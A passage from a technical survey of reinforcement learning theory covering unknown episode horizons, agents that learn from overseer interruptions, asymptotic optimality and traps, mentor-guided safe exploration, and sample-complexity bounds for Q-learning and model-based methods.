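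One common way to compute this direction averages over the states that the agent visits. This average leaves out how long the episodes were, so the correct formula multiplies it by the expected episode length. Programmers often drop this factor, reasoning that it only rescales the learning rate, which they tune anyway. Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out that the factor changes as the policy improves. In their version of a standard task, in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, episodes shrank from about 10,000 steps to about 100 during training. Leaving out the factor therefore makes the effective learning rate about 100 times larger by the end than at the start.

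When the learning rate was tuned separately for each method, learning was usually faster with the correct formulas. In a simulation of molecular motion, they converged about twice as fast. A different formula, which sums over whole trajectories, needs no correction.

When actions affect survival, the designer also has to choose the zero point of the reward carefully. Suppose one way of driving earns 4 per minute with a 10% risk of a crash each minute, and another earns 6 with a 20% risk. The expected totals are 40 and 30. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes them to 10 and 15, so the riskier driving now has the higher total. If both had the same risk, the subtraction would not change their ranking. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in a model where the chance of survival depends on the state and the action, adding a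 constant to every reward adds a term proportional to the probability of survival.

### No distribution at all

If the distribution of τ is unknown, we can ask for a guarantee that holds whenever the run stops. This amounts to letting an opponent choose the τ at which the learner does worst.

In *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon*, Luo and Schapire (2013) analyse a game in which the opponent decides when to stop. In each round, the learner divides its bets among several actions, and the opponent then reveals how much each action loses. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action. An opponent who wants to maximise regret would never stop the game, because regret can keep growing. Luo and Schapire therefore divide the regret by the smallest regret a learner could have guaranteed if it had known the game's length from the start.

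The choice of scale matters for learners A and B too. After step 2,000, A falls further behind B with every step, so A's worst-case shortfall is infinite. Judged by ratios, however, A is the safe choice, because it always has at least 90% as much reward as B, while B has none during the first 200 steps.

Luo and Schapire proved that, in a game with two actions, not knowing the game's length raises the guaranteed regret by a factor of at least √2. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best guarantee that holds at every step t is about 0.653 × √t. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives an algorithm whose regret is at most about 0.399 × √T + 1.3 when the length T is known. In a long game, not knowing when it will stop therefore raises the guaranteed regret by about 64%. After 10,000 rounds, the guarantee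 is about 65 if the length is unknown and about 41 if it is known.

Luo and Schapire found that discounting, which treats the stop as a small constant risk at each step, fails in their game. A learner that assumes a constant risk can do badly in a particular run, even though its average would be good if the assumption were true. A learner that assumes all lengths up to some huge number are equally likely can also do badly, and it seems to end up giving every action equal weight, however the actions have performed. Luo and Schapire also found a family of distributions that works. A learner that acts as if the length came from one of these keeps its regret within a constant multiple of √T for every T, even if an opponent controls the stop.

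In this game, not knowing when the run will stop worsens the result by a constant factor, but in other problems that factor can grow without limit. *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty* (2022) considers a decision-maker with a limited stock of resources who knows only the earliest and latest possible end. The decision-maker may leave resources unused if the end comes early, or run out if it comes late. As the ratio between the latest and earliest end grows, the share of the ideal result that any algorithm can guarantee falls to zero. If the length has no upper limit, no algorithm can guarantee any positive share.

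### A passenger who can end the ride

An overseer's decision to stop usually depends on what the agent has done, and often on more than its latest action. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, may put up with one sharp lane change but end the ride after the third. Such decisions are neither purely random nor adversarial.

Tennenholtz and colleagues model this with what they call a Termination Markov decision process. Each action in each state has a cost to the overseer, which the agent can't see. The costs add up over the episode. If the sum so far is C, the overseer ends the episode with probability

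1 / (1 + e^(b − C)),

where b sets the overseer's patience. With b = 5, the risk at a given step is about 0.7% for a driver who has done nothing wrong, 12% once the accumulated cost reaches 3, and 50% once it reaches 5. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes. If all costs are zero, the risk is constant and the model reduces to ordinary discounting.

The current state alone is not enough to predict the stop, because two cars in the same position can have different histories. If the agent knew the costs, it could act optimally using the state and the running total C, without remembering the whole history.

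The agent estimates the costs by finding the values that make the observed interruptions most likely. Steps without an interruption also count as evidence, since a passenger who stays quiet after a sharp turn has shown that the turn was tolerable. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step. Learning is slow when the probability of a stop is close to 0 or 1, because another mistake then barely changes that probability.

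Their theoretical algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it assumes high rewards and low costs where it is uncertain. The bound on its regret over K episodes grows as √K, so the average gap goes to zero. But the bound also includes a factor of H^4.25, where H is the episode length. With episodes of 100 steps and every other factor set to 1, the agent would need about ten trillion episodes before the bound on its average gap fell below 100, the largest gap possible. The bound shows that interruptions carry enough information to learn from, but it can't be used to predict how well the agent will do in a realistic run.

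Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a practical version called TermPG. It uses neural networks to estimate the costs, gives the policy their running total as an extra input, and uses the predicted chance of surviving each step as its discount factor. One test was a driving game in which a simulated passenger disliked the coins on the road. In another version of the game, the interruptions came from a model of human passengers, trained on 512 examples from five people who watched recorded driving and ended the ride when they felt "continual discomfort". The remaining tests used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with made-up costs for behaviour such as keeping the paddle in certain parts of the screen.

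The table gives the average reward over five training runs. The comparison methods were a standard policy-gradient method that ignores interruptions, one with a memory of past steps, and one that subtracts a fixed penalty for each interruption.

| Task | Best rival | TermPG | TermPG without the survival discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Driving, human passengers | 7.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
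| Space Invaders | 7.6 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Asterix | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

TermPG had the highest average in every row, though with human passengers and in Asterix the lead was small compared with the variation between runs. Without the survival discount (last column), it did worse than the best competing method in five of the six tasks, even though it still had its estimates of the overseer's costs. Apparently the agent needs more than those estimates and must also weight future rewards by its chance of still running to collect them.

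TermPG took 67% longer to train than the standard method. Also subtracting the estimated costs from the reward raised the score with human passengers to 11.8 but lowered the Breakout score to 2.3.

All of this depends on the agent continuing to learn after it is interrupted. It learns what the passenger dislikes from hundreds of interrupted rides. An overseer who ends the whole learning run interrupts it only once, and the agent can't learn from that interruption because the run is over.

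### Optimal from inside a trap

An agent can also end its own run by breaking something it can't repair. The convergence results in the previous section mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can always get back to any state. Every mistake is then temporary, so the agent can safely try everything.

Marcus Hutter and others have studied what remains possible without this assumption. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The environment may have hidden parts, may change over time and never resets. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1 as well. Lattimore and Hutter proposed two kinds of limit guarantee for this setting in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011):

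- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero with probability 1.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

In a two-armed bandit, a strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the better arm must approach 1, but a weakly optimal agent may still pull the worse arm with probability 1 at some steps, as long as those steps become increasingly rare.

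Both definitions measure the gap between the agent's value and the best value possible from its current situation onward. Suppose we give the pump agent a third action, which blows up the factory and makes all later rewards zero. If the agent takes it on the first day, it loses a value of 40. But from the second day on, every policy is worth zero, including the best one, so the gap is zero and the agent behaves optimally for ever. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses the same kind of example, an agent that destroys itself at the first step, to warn that asymptotic optimality does not guarantee good results.

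Measuring the gap from the start would avoid this absurdity, but then no agent could succeed in every environment. If one of two unfamiliar doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent misery, an agent with no other information has to guess. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only nontrivial objective standard left for general environments, but adds that this standard gives the agent no reason to avoid traps.

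### Why the agent has to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually seek out traps, which is worse than having no incentive to avoid them.

Their theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards for ever. They call this assumption "No Heaven". It allows occasional maximal rewards, even infinitely many of them, and rules out only environments so good that an agent could reasonably stop looking for anything better.

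Suppose an environment contains a red button that the agent has the chance to press again and again. The agent presses it 50 times, sees nothing useful, and never presses it again. A second environment is identical, except that the 51st press brings maximal reward forever. Because the agent never makes that press, it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second environment, it could get a value of 1 at any time by pressing the button, but by the No Heaven assumption, its actual value keeps falling short of 1 by some fixed amount. Because this gap doesn't go to zero, the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the second environment.

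But the definition requires the agent to succeed in every computable environment, including the second one, so the agent must press the button a 51st time. The same argument applies to every later press. It also applies to any sequence of actions, of any length, from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

Suppose one of these sequences can destroy the agent, and each attempt does so with probability at least ε. Then the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.1%, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000. Since the agent makes infinitely many attempts, it can survive forever only if the opportunity disappears. This gives the theorem that, with probability 1, the agent either ends up destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen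 and colleagues call being incapacitated.

Almost the same result holds for weakly optimal agents, but the dangerous opportunity has to keep arising in a positive fraction of steps. The known asymptotically optimal agents do not need the No Heaven assumption, because their exploration makes them try everything anyway.

People do not behave like asymptotically optimal agents. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

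### How far the theorem reaches

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself. They argue that a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find some way to do so, and that losing every such way would mean losing most of its abilities. They grant that this makes no sense for a chess program. It also seems wrong for an agent whose owner has removed the dangers, for example by putting a fence along a cliff, since that agent counts as incapacitated but may work perfectly well. Under the theorem, any event, not only destruction, either happens or eventually becomes out of reach.

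The argument also requires the agent to succeed in every computable environment. It would fail if the agent knew that a button does the same thing every time, because that would rule out the second environment. An agent that knew which actions were dangerous could dismiss the possibility that they lead to heaven, and avoid them. Engineers usually have some knowledge of this kind. Cohen and colleagues chose the broad setting because they wanted to understand advanced agents in the real world, which is not a small, fully observable Markov decision process.

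The theorem also gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. Like the delayed learner in the previous section, an agent can put off all risky exploration for a billion steps and still be asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will be destroyed in a shorter run.

The theorem does show what a designer gives up by requiring a guarantee in the limit. An agent that weighs risks sensibly may have to stop exploring for good, and it then loses that guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can always get a reward of 0.5 from a safe action. A second action gives no reward at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. The agent begins with even odds that this will never happen, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries again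 at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so on its evidence the agent should keep to the safe action from then on, even though it will lose half of the available reward for ever if it is wrong.

### Letting a mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent with the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program and need not be an expert. Mentee explores by handing control to the mentor and exploits by taking the actions that look best given its beliefs about the environment.

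Mentee starts with probabilities for every possible environment and for every policy the mentor might be following. It then calculates how much it expects its beliefs to change if the mentor takes over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to ask the mentor to take over. Since its initial uncertainty is finite, there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of asking goes to zero. In the limit, Mentee's value is at least that of the mentor's policy.

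Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward with probability 0.75, and others were traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

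Exploration is safe if the mentor is careful, but Mentee can walk into a trap while exploiting if it mistakes an unsafe square for a safe one. The guarantee would still hold, because it applies only in the limit and, like asymptotic optimality, compares policies from wherever the agent is now. A trapped Mentee meets it by matching what the mentor would do from inside the same trap.

Later work replaced both features. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure the agent by its chance of getting through T steps without a catastrophe. They prove that even with a mentor who could avoid catastrophe with certainty, in the worst case an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn and if advice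 given in one situation also holds in similar ones.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to reward in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then goes its own way. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent falls into hell, the agent's regret is almost as large as the length of the run, as it should be. The agent asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from those in which it has already had relevant advice, and otherwise relies mostly on what it has learned. Ignoring logarithmic factors, both its regret and the number of times it asks are at most proportional to

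T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both therefore become negligible per step as T grows, but very slowly. With n = 1, cutting the bound on the average loss per step to a tenth takes a run 10,000 times as long. With n = 10, it takes a run 10²² times as long. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are.

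The algorithm also needs T, the length of the run, as an input, because it uses T to set how unfamiliar a situation must be before it asks for help. Plaut and colleagues say that a standard trick removes this requirement, in which the agent guesses a length and restarts with a doubled guess whenever the run outlasts it. But this can't fully preserve the protection against catastrophe, because restarting doesn't undo the risk already taken under a guess that was too short. For the total risk to shrink towards zero as runs get longer, the agent has to be more careful from the first step of a longer run, so it needs the length in advance.

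## Finite-sample bounds: how much experience is enough

A finite-sample bound guarantees that after a stated amount of experience, the error is below a stated size with a stated probability, whereas a limit guarantee establishes only that the algorithm converges eventually. The amount of experience needed is called the sample complexity.

### One arm

The simplest case is a bandit arm whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and whose average we want to know. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can push an observed average away from the true one. In the form given by Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, it implies that the average of n independent pulls is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

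n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 185 pulls are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 18,450 pulls, because ten times the accuracy requires 100 times the data. Raising the confidence takes far less extra data. Going from 95% to 99.9% at an accuracy of 0.1 increases the number of pulls from 185 to 381.

The formula also gives the margin of error for a given number of pulls. If the run will stop after 500 pulls, the average will be within about 0.061 of the true mean with 95% confidence. This holds only if the number of pulls is fixed in advance, and an unpredictable stop needs somewhat wider margins.

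Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the rewards, while Bernstein's also uses their variance, which helps when most outcomes are alike. For an arm that pays 1 in one pull out of 100 and otherwise nothing, about 1,390 pulls are enough for an accuracy of 0.01 under Bernstein's inequality, compared with 18,450 under Hoeffding's.

### From one arm to a policy

A reinforcement learner has to estimate many averages accurately at once. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, and all 100 averages must be within 0.1 of their true values with 95% confidence. By the union bound, the chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is enough to allow each a failure probability of 0.05/100. The formula then gives 415 samples of each pair instead of 185. Estimating 100 averages instead of one therefore takes only a little more than twice as many samples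 per average, which is why sample-complexity bounds contain the logarithm of the number of pairs.

The future costs far more. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This number, the effective horizon, is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. It enters the calculation several times:

- The learner is averaging the values of next states, which can range up to 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's margin is therefore wider by that factor.
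- Each estimate rests on other estimates. An error of size e at every step adds up to e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e/(1 − γ).

Together these multiply the error by 1/(1 − γ)². The number of samples needed grows with the square of the accuracy required, so the learner needs on the order of 1/(1 − γ)⁴ samples per pair. Slightly wrong estimates can do further harm because the policy relies on them at every step. A crude calculation of this harm multiplies the error by another 1/(1 − γ), which raises the requirement to the order of 1/(1 − γ)⁶ samples per pair.

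The crude calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes the worst luck at every step. A run's total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most 1/(1 − γ)², and the variances from the individual steps must add up to that total. About 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so the average variance per step is at most about 1/(1 − γ), and the typical effect of luck in one step is the square root of this. Adding these effects over the effective horizon gives an error proportional to 1/(1 − γ)^1.5, so the number of samples needed grows only as 1/(1 − γ)³.

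The third power is also the best possible. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that, up to a constant factor, learning a policy within ε of the best takes

S × A × ln(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples in the worst case, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The result assumes a simulator that can produce a sample of any pair on request, and a learner that decides in advance how many samples of each pair to draw. The method that achieves it is the obvious one: estimate every transition probability by its observed frequency, then calculate the best policy as if the estimates were true.

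### The first finite bounds

These results came after three decades of convergence proofs and much cruder bounds. *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, by Kearns and Singh (1998), gave the first finite-sample bounds for Q-learning and for the method just described, which they called indirect and is now usually called model-based. Their main idea was to separate how good the experience is from how well the algorithm uses it, which the convergence theorems don't do. They imagined an ideal source of experience that tries every state-action pair once per call, and asked how many calls each method needs.

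Q-learning and model-based learning both needed few calls. For model-based learning in an environment with N states, the number of calls grows as 1/ε² and only as the logarithm of N. The bound for Q-learning, in a variant that averages many samples before each update, is larger by just a factor of log(1/ε). Kearns and Singh also showed that model-based learning doesn't need an accurate model, which answered the common objection that learning one takes far more experience than learning a good policy. With a million state-action pairs, Hoeffding's formula gives about 875 samples of each as enough to estimate every average to within 0.1. If an action can lead to any of a million states, a model built from 875 samples assigns probability zero to nearly all of them, so it describes the environment badly. But it still gives good averages, just as a poll of 1,000 voters predicts an election without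 describing every voter.

Real experience is less evenly spread. For an agent that explores by a fixed policy, the bound grows by a factor that depends on how rarely the policy visits the rarest state-action pair and on the mixing time, which is how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. If the agent never tries some action, there is no bound for the full environment. Kearns and Singh suggest comparing such an agent with the best policy in a smaller environment that leaves out every pair the agent visits less often than some threshold. If the threshold falls as experience grows, the smaller environment approaches the full one.

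This leaves open how an agent should explore when it starts with no knowledge and has no simulator. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), the same two researchers pointed out that all previous guarantees for general Markov decision processes were asymptotic. Their algorithm E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit) was the first with a finite one. It works roughly as follows:

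1. The agent calls a state "known" once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the transitions well.
2. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there.
3. In a known state, it uses its model of the known states to check whether it can already do nearly as well as the best policy without leaving them. If so, it does that.
4. Otherwise the best policy must gain something outside the known states, so there is a plan that reaches an unknown state with a reasonable probability within a limited time. The agent follows that plan.

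Exploration must end, because each successful attempt adds to the data on an unknown state, and every state becomes known after a limited number of visits. With high probability, the total number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε, 1/δ, the largest reward and a time scale T.

With discounting, T is the effective horizon. Without it, T is the time a policy needs before its average reward comes close to its long-run level, and no algorithm can avoid this delay. Kearns and Singh give the example of a state that gives no reward and leads, with a small probability at each step, to a state that gives a large reward forever. If the probability is one in a thousand, even an agent that knows everything would wait about 1,000 steps on average. As with the three reward streams earlier, the best policy depends on the length of the run. The guarantee is therefore that, in a number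 of steps polynomial in T, the agent does almost as well as the best policy that settles within T steps.

The discounted guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, covers the policy's performance only from the state where the agent ends up, because the agent cannot recover early losses under heavy discounting.

### Convergent, and hopelessly slow

E³ showed that fast learning is possible in principle. Meanwhile, researchers had found that Q-learning, with step sizes that fully satisfy the convergence theorem, can be extraordinarily slow. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvári (1997) studied the step size 1/n on a pair's nth update. If the agent samples all pairs equally often and γ is above 1/2, his bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

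t^(−(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9, the exponent is −0.1, and halving the bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many steps. With γ = 0.99, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many, or about 10³⁰. Uneven sampling weakens the bound further, because the exponent is multiplied by the ratio of the lowest sampling frequency to the highest. If the rarest state-action pair comes up a tenth as often as the most common one, halving the bound takes about 10³⁰ times as many steps even with γ = 0.9.

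Szepesvári stresses that this is only an upper bound, so the error may shrink faster than the bound. The bound also contains a constant that he does not calculate, and it holds only for sufficiently large t. It therefore gives a rate of improvement but not the time needed to make the error small.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* that with step size 1/n, the time Q-learning needs grows exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), and they give a simple example that does take exponentially long. With step size 1/n^ω, for any ω between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only polynomially in 1/(1 − γ).

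The effect occurs even without randomness, as in an environment with one state, one action and no reward. The true value is 0, the estimate starts at 1, and γ = 0.9. Each update's target is 0.9 times the current estimate, so an update with step size α removes only a fraction 0.1 × α of the error. The table compares three step sizes, all of which satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem.

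| Step size at the nth update | Error after 1,000 updates | Error after a million | Updates until the error is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.47 | 0.24 | about 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1/n^0.8 | 0.21 | 0.0006 | about 100,000 |
| 1/(1 + 0.1n) | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 990 |

At a million updates per second, the first learner would take about 1.6 million years to reach an accuracy that the third reaches in a millisecond. Both have the same guarantee in the limit, and they differ only in that the third learner's schedule shrinks more slowly at first, by a factor set by 1 − γ.

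The example also contradicts Kearns and Singh's remark in the 1998 paper that their results could be generalised to ordinary Q-learning with step size 1/n. This can't be right for the estimates themselves at γ = 0.9, because reducing their error to ε then takes on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates, not 1/ε².

### How fast Q-learning can be

In environments with random transitions, large steps have a price, because they let luck move the estimates. Finding the best compromise took until 2021. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, prove that with a step size like the one in the table's last row, Q-learning estimates every value to within ε using on the order of

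S × A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples, apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bounds had the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ). They also construct an environment with four states and two actions in which Q-learning really does need the fourth power, so a better proof can't improve the bound any further.

The fourth power is worse than the third, which model-based learning achieves. The gap comes from the maximum in the Q-learning target. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and the agent's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. Q-learning passes this overestimate on from state to state. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and Li and colleagues show that the same update rule then achieves the third power.

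To put numbers in, consider an environment with 100 states and four actions, and ask for an error of 1% of the largest possible value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two formulas give:

| γ | Target error | Q-learning | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 400 million samples | 40 million |
| 0.99 | 1 | 40 billion samples | 400 million |

When the accuracy target is a fixed percentage and the effective horizon grows tenfold, the model-based learner needs ten times as many samples and Q-learning needs a hundred times as many. But Q-learning stores only one number per state-action pair, whereas a model may have to store the probabilities of many next states. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether any method can keep this memory advantage and still learn as fast as possible in every regime.

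The choice of step size also depends on how much is known about when the run will end. A constant step size gives the same sample complexity as the shrinking schedule, but the right constant depends on the planned number of updates. The shrinking schedule depends on that number only through logarithms, so its performance degrades much less if the run ends at a different time.

### Long-run averages

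Without discounting, 1/(1 − γ) is infinite, so these bounds are infinite too and guarantee nothing. For the long-run average reward, Chen and Nanda (2025) gave the first finite-time results on Q-learning from a single stream of experience, in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*. They show that the average squared error of the final estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many steps, whatever the environment. They ignore errors that raise or lower all estimates equally, because such errors don't change which action looks best.

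The result needs a separate step size for each pair, based on the number of visits to that pair. Chen and Nanda show that with one schedule for all pairs, such as 1/k at step k, the algorithm generally fails to converge to the right answer because frequently visited pairs get too much weight. The computer-checked proof confirms that discounted Q-learning does converge to the right answer with a single schedule.

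Their theorem also assumes that a single update, on average, shrinks the difference between any two tables of estimates by a fixed factor. The pump example doesn't satisfy this assumption, because running a worn pump always leaves it worn and repairing it always makes it good, so the two choices have no outcome in common after one step. They can have one after two steps, since a repaired pump may have worn out again. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, by Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), relies on this kind of shrinking over J steps. It proves a rate of 1/k for agents that choose among options, which are actions lasting several steps, such as walking from one hallway to the next. But the bound also contains J⁴, and the theory guarantees only that J is at most the number of state-option pairs. With 100 states and four options, J⁴ could be as large as 26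 billion.

Much more is known when a simulator is available. Zurek and Chen settle the worst-case sample complexity here as well, up to constants. Their bound uses the span instead of the effective horizon. The span measures how much the total reward can depend on the starting state when the agent acts optimally. One version of their method requires an upper limit on the span in advance. A second version does not, but its bound includes the diameter, which is the average time needed to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. The diameter is never smaller than the span and can be much larger.

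*Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that, without a simulator, no agent learning from a single stream of experience can be sure to identify a nearly optimal policy within a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the span. This is because a poor policy can be ahead of the best one for the first N steps, and N can be arbitrarily large while those three quantities stay the same.

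### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The results so far take the amount of experience as given, but in best-policy identification the agent decides when to stop. It continues until it can identify the best policy with error probability below δ, and the aim is to minimize the average number of steps this takes.

*Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) presents Navigate and Stop, an algorithm for this problem. It starts from a lower bound on the number of steps, which also gives the ideal share of samples for each state-action pair. Those shares depend on the unknown environment, so the agent calculates them for its current model, moves through the environment to approach them, updates the model and repeats. It stops when the evidence for the current best policy is strong enough to pass a statistical test.

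The required number of steps is roughly a constant, the characteristic time, multiplied by ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of error. Navigate and Stop achieves this only in the limit as δ goes to zero, which means as the required confidence approaches 100%. Like a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited experience, this doesn't bound the number of steps needed in practice. For example, if the characteristic time is 100, an algorithm that takes 1,000,000 + 100 × ln(1/δ) steps is asymptotically optimal, but at 95% confidence it needs about 1,000,300 steps, compared with the 300 given by the formula.

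*Non-Asymptotic Best Policy Identification Guarantees in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the first bounds for Navigate and Stop at a fixed δ, for environments with deterministic rewards. The number of steps depends on the characteristic time, how well connected the environment is, and how sharply the ideal shares change with the model. Even for bandits, the best-known algorithm of this type lacked a finite-time analysis until Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) supplied one in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop*.

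All these algorithms assume that nobody interrupts them. If the money runs out before the test succeeds, the agent has a best guess but no guarantee of its quality. *Instance-Dependent Fixed-Budget Pure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and Jun, 2026) presents algorithms that take the number of interactions as given and need neither ε nor δ. The guarantee bounds the probability of being within ε of the best policy, simultaneously for all ε above a threshold that depends on the budget. This is close to what someone whose run may be cut short would want, except that the budget must be known in advance.

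### Three samples or two million

One could object that most finite-sample bounds are as useless in practice as the limit guarantees they replace, and the pump example supports this. Zurek and Chen give an explicit constant for their discounted bound, so we can calculate the number of samples it requires. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it takes about 1.8 million samples of each state-action pair to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the agent doesn't end up with the policy of never repairing.

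The number of samples actually needed is three. Because the rewards are known, a model-based learner can be wrong only about the chance that a good pump wears out, which is 1/4. Solving the equations for other values shows that repairing is the better choice as long as the estimated chance is below 3/4. With three samples, the learner chooses wrongly only if the pump wears out all three times, which has a probability of 1/64.

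Part of the discrepancy comes from constants. Zurek and Chen's bound is sharp "up to constant factors", but the constant in their upper bound, which they did not try to optimise, is nearly 100 million times the one in their lower bound. A worst-case bound over all environments will also always be loose for a pump with two states.

A bound also has a burn-in, the experience needed before it becomes informative. In the pump example, the bound is weaker than what is trivially true of every policy until the agent has about 49,000 samples of each pair. The burn-in was much longer in earlier analyses. In an environment with 10,000 states and γ = 0.9, the 2013 analysis by Azar and colleagues applies only to errors below about 0.03, so it begins to hold at around a million samples per pair, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The same calculation gives about 100 for the 2020 analysis by Agarwal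 and colleagues and about 10 for that of Zurek and Chen, which covers every meaningful level of accuracy. For someone who may have to stop early, this progress matters more than any change in the rate, because the older bounds gave no guarantee for short runs.

Unknown parameters are harder to deal with. Mixing times, spans and diameters are properties of the environment that the agent is trying to learn. Some algorithms don't need them as inputs, but their users still can't calculate the bound without them. The number of states is usually known, but it can be too large for any bound proportional to it to be useful. For example, an agent that sees 100 black-and-white pixels has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete finite-sample results exist only for relatively basic settings, mostly with a finite table of states and no neural networks.

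### Bounds that depend on the problem at hand

The difference between three and 1.8 million shows how much easier a particular environment can be than the worst case. Instance-dependent bounds are meant to reflect this. Suppose an agent has to find the better of two arms. If their averages are 0.9 and 0.5, estimating each to within 0.2 is enough, and by Hoeffding's inequality 55 pulls of each arm suffice for 95% confidence. If the averages are 0.51 and 0.50, the same approach takes about 88,000 pulls of each. A worst-case bound has to allow for the second pair even when the agent faces the first.

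Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, extend this idea to episodic tasks. Their bounds depend on how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state. When these differences are large, the reward lost through learning grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. As they shrink, the bound changes smoothly into the worst-case bound, which grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

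*Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) gives a bound for Q-learning whose main term depends on how random the environment is. It replaces the square of the largest possible value, used in Even-Dar and Mansour's earlier bound, with the largest variance of a single target, calculated with the correct estimates. This term is therefore zero in an environment without randomness. In the pump example, the squared value is 50² = 2,500. The only random target is that of running a good pump, which is 42 if the pump survives the day and 34 if it wears out, so the largest variance is 12.

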